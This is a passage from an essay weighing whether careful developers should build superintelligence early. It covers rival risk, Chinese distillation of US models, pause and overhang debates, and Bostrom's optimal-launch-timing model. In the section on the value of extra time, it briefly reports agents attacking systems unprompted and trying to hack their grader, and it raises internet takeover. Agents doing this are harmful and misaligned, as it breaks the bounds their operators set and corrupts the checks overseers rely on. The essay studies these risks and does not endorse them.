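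The physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, but by 1944 they overestimated how close Germany was to building one. A developer that builds only because of a rival should therefore say in advance what news about the rival would make it stop, and keep looking for that news. Otherwise it will probably find new reasons to continue, as the Manhattan Project did. Some of those reasons may be good, but the developer would need to defend them separately from its fear of the rival.

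The overestimate of the German uranium program is one case, and it does not show that people usually exaggerate their rivals. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program. Outsiders can also learn far more about Chinese AI than they could about the German program, because Chinese companies release their models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones.

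China's aims are harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Brookings describes national plans to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government services. Anthropic replies that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and is highly motivated to lead. Both accounts may be correct, since a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

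### Copying the leader

The Manhattan Project also helped a rival. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union, whose first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

An AI developer's rivals can learn from its model without spying, through distillation, in which engineers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one that they can use. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that these companies had sent millions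 of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but they object to the companies misusing accounts and trying to get around the developers' restrictions, which would make any resulting advantage unfair in the sense defined above. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

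Accounts differ on how much of China's progress distillation explains. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), its growing use could undercut American limits on chip sales to China, because Chinese developers can draw on American models' abilities. Anthropic, which loses business to cheaper copies, treats distillation as one of several causes, along with Chinese companies' talent and their access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centers.

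The answer affects how dangerous it would be for the leader to slow down. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind and copying accounts for half its speed. If the American companies stopped completely, it could catch up in eight months by continuing to copy their existing models. It would then have nothing better to copy and would move at half speed, so it would need 24 months to make the progress it used to make in 12. If copying accounted for only a tenth of its speed, the same progress would take about 13 months.

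Anyone who believes Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation should therefore worry more about new American models speeding them up than about those companies racing ahead during an American pause. American companies could limit the copying by not releasing their best models, but they would then have fewer customers to pay for the next ones.

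## Whether to build early or wait

Premise 5 is that careful developers reduce the danger from unscrupulous rivals by building superhuman machine intelligence early, rather than waiting or only preparing. "When, not if" does not support this premise, because it does not specify a date. A person who is sure to need an operation someday can still ask whether to have it this week or after the surgeon has had more practice.

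### Three ways to be proactive

Developers can prepare for a danger in at least three ways. They can make AI systems more powerful, which people who want to build early often call being proactive. They can also improve safety methods, such as tests that reveal whether a model is deceiving its operators, or help prepare institutions, such as inspectorates, laws and emergency plans.

Suppose the first four premises are true: the machine is possible, someone will build it whatever others decide, abstaining changes only who builds it, and unscrupulous developers gain a dangerous advantage if careful ones abstain. Doing nothing would then be a mistake, but the premises don't show which preparation would help most. Better safety methods would help if a rival is careless but willing to use them. Patched software, stockpiled vaccines and control over chips would limit what a hostile rival could do.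 The careful developer would have to concentrate on capabilities only if nothing but another superhuman machine could stop a hostile one, which doesn't follow from the four premises.

Even then, being able to build the machine might be enough. Japan has the plutonium and the engineers to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has never made any. A developer could similarly keep its chips, staff and designs ready. This would fail if an intelligence explosion gave the rival a decisive advantage before the developer could catch up.

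MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for preparing institutions. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that officials would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide in 24 hours.

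MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving such problems to an aligned superintelligence, because some will arise before it exists and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. They suggest spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help officials make decisions, and starting work on property rights in space, all of which can begin without a superhuman machine.

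The three kinds of work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A safety team can therefore advance capabilities without meaning to.

### Arguments for building early

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure aging and most diseases, each year of delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths. The need for years of testing wouldn't change this, because delaying the machine by a year would still delay the cures by a year. A stronger objection to building early is that a machine nobody can control might kill everyone alive, about 130 times as many people as die in a year. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much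 a year's delay would reduce that risk.

Specialized AI might also find some of the cures. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter complained that the paper gives too little weight to biotechnology as another route to longer life. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said technical progress had been slow.

Superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made rough estimates of the risk of extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. His estimates for all causes except AI total about 9 percent over the next century, or 0.09 percent a year. Even if superintelligence would remove all of this risk, waiting a year to build it would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points.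 But much of Ord's 9 percent comes from engineered pandemics, which AI short of superintelligence could make more likely. If so, a long pause just before superintelligence would be especially dangerous.

According to the overhang argument, computing power keeps growing during a delay, so progress is more sudden when it resumes. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year halt to training. They could then skip several generations of models without anyone having learned from them.

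Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips as well as training, or by lifting the halt in stages. If they let developers double the size of their training runs every three months, developers would take a year to use up the sixteenfold increase. An overhang shortens a delay but doesn't eliminate it. In Gan's model, a developer that halves its research effort takes 22 months instead of 18, because its growing computing power makes up for most of the loss.

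Other people fear that a pause would end AI development for good. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post by wolajacy (2026), attributes progress in AI to better chips and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and investors scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding, and leave only better chips to drive progress. The post calls never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* similarly argues that countries may never lift their bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing. Bostrom adds that the people who control the decision may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each generation of them could have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

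Katja Grace thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the worry that it would to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case he can never get warm again. A company could also pause without going out of business. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) favors a pause in which the company moves its researchers to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else stops. Even an AI winter would not last forever. If chips doubled in power every two years and superintelligence needed a hundred times more computing power, better chips alone would provide that much power in about 13 years.

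The fear of a permanent stop also conflicts with premise 2, that someone will build the machine whatever others decide. If a pause could end AI development for good, premise 2 is false. The fear doesn't fit well with the overhang argument either, because computing power will not pile up if investors stop paying for chips.

### Arguments for waiting

Waiting reduces the risk only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A developer that slows down is exposed to the first danger for longer but knows more about safety when it trains each stronger model. In his illustrative numbers, a year of safety research removes 64 percent of the danger at every later stage, so slowing down prevents much more danger than it adds. If researchers learned nothing,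 slowing down would only prolong the exposure.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. For example, it would be better to have a reliable test for hidden aims in AI systems before anyone builds a system capable of hiding them. Someone can believe that both will certainly arrive and still care which comes first. The idea is therefore compatible with "when, not if" but counts against premise 5, at least when building early means advancing capabilities faster than safety.

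According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that people probably should not celebrate faster computer hardware. He also noted that someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to prefer speed, since advanced technology might save them. His 2026 paper develops that idea.

Amodei thinks the value of extra time depends on which models researchers can study. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he wondered what they would do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models. These models are also more dangerous. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems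 without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet.

This is a good reason to think that a year of safety research is worth more now than it was in 2023. The argument is weaker for institutions, because governments did not need better models to start work on chip registries and inspections. If they had started in 2023, a slowdown would be easier to verify today.

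If extra time is more valuable with better models, perhaps developers should slow down only at the last moment. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recommends this if nobody can arrange a global pause. Careful companies would use up their lead just before superintelligence, when nearly superintelligent systems could help with alignment research. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one in that case. *AI pause the case for ASAP* objects that developers cannot stop at a precise moment, because slowing down takes time, and argues that pausing now would make a later pause more likely. Bostrom worries that people would instead find an early pause pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

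*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the choice between an early and a late pause. Stronger AI may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn late has less time to go out of date. But knowledge gained early protects people during more of AI's development. In one case, a pause when AI first automates programming reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. If safety knowledge went out of date faster, a late pause would look better.

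### Bostrom's model of the best date

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. He prefers this to a comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe.

He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* also counted people who would never be born if humanity died out, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

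In the simplest version of the 2026 model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

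People could also wait for the risk to fall. Let p₀ be the risk of disaster if they launch today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. In other words, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

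| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch when risk falls to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

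If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so it is usually best to launch at once. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

The results also depend on how people value the extra years. The next table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50 percent. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

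| Assumption | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Delay if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects a "safety windfall" once the machine exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, the machine is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, before progress slows again. If the risk is 50 percent today, the best pause after the machine is ready lasts 1.3 years.

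If people could skip the first five years, their best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would accept a 26 percent risk of killing everyone, instead of 20 percent, to launch five years sooner.

He also considers what would change the best launch date. Effective anti-aging treatments would make waiting less harmful, while near-superintelligent AI that made the world more dangerous would make it more harmful. Safety tests help because people can launch sooner if the machine passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the wait and slightly increase the risk.

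Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, healthy and rich ones. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with ten years left should launch when it reaches 48 percent, and someone with seventy years left should wait until it reaches 11 percent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations and never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000.

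Responding to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that philosophers can usefully work out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. This is reasonable, but the paper also leaves out much of what living people want. As other commenters pointed out, many of them care about their descendants and the survival of humanity. One commenter also raised outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The model omits these concerns, and including them would make its recommendations more cautious.

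The model gives little support to premise 5. It includes no rivals, so its reasons for speed would be just as strong if every developer were careful. Its recommended strategy also includes a pause before launch, and a developer needs a lead to pause without being overtaken.

### The value of one more year

Suppose a machine launched today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and another year of safety research would reduce this to 18 percent. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 percent of the people alive today will die during that year. If the machine launches today, a randomly chosen person has an 80 percent chance of living to benefit from it. If it launches next year, the chance is 0.9924 × 0.82, or 81.4 percent, so it is better to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if a year's research reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

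Bostrom's basic formula gives a best delay of only eight months in this case, but with realistic death rates it is about ten years, assuming that the risk keeps falling by 10 percent a year. The formula assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which is more than three times the actual rate. This assumption gives the right average lifespan, but real people die mostly in old age, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay. Using realistic death rates matters less in the versions where people discount the future, because impatience is then much of the reason not to wait.

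Someone who cares only about humanity's survival has even less to lose by waiting. Using Ord's figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, it is best to wait until the risk is below 1 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 2 percent a year, it is best to launch at a risk of 4 to 5 percent. Binder (2021) also weighed the danger of AI against other dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

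A rival can make launching now the better choice. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of launching during the year, and its machine would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. A person's chance of living to benefit is then 78 percent if the careful developer waits and 80 percent if it launches now. If the rival has only a 5 percent chance of launching, the two choices are about equal. Premise 5 is therefore plausible when a much more dangerous rival is close behind, but much less plausible when the careful developer leads by several years.

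### The precautionary and proactionary principles

Since nobody knows these numbers, some people rely on general principles instead. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stricter Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under it, developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it.

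The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It defends the freedom to innovate but, despite its name, does not tell people to act first. It requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to count the benefits people would lose. He would consider restrictions only if the possible harm is severe and reasonably likely, and would give less weight to harm people can adapt to. He would also prioritize immediate, well-established harms over distant, uncertain ones, and irreversible harms over temporary ones.

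Superintelligence could cause irreversible harm, but deaths during a delay are irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Defenders of the principle can answer that people could end a mistaken delay but could not undo extinction.

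More's principle supports early building less than it first appears to. Innovators usually learn from their mistakes, but nobody can learn from or adapt to extinction. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent, as Evan Hubinger does, should therefore consider strict limits justified even by More's standards. Someone who regards the danger as speculative would give priority to people dying now. The two principles differ most when nobody can estimate the probability, because developers must then wait under the Wingspread version but may continue under More's. But unscrupulous developers could also continue under More's principle, so it doesn't specifically support having careful developers build first.
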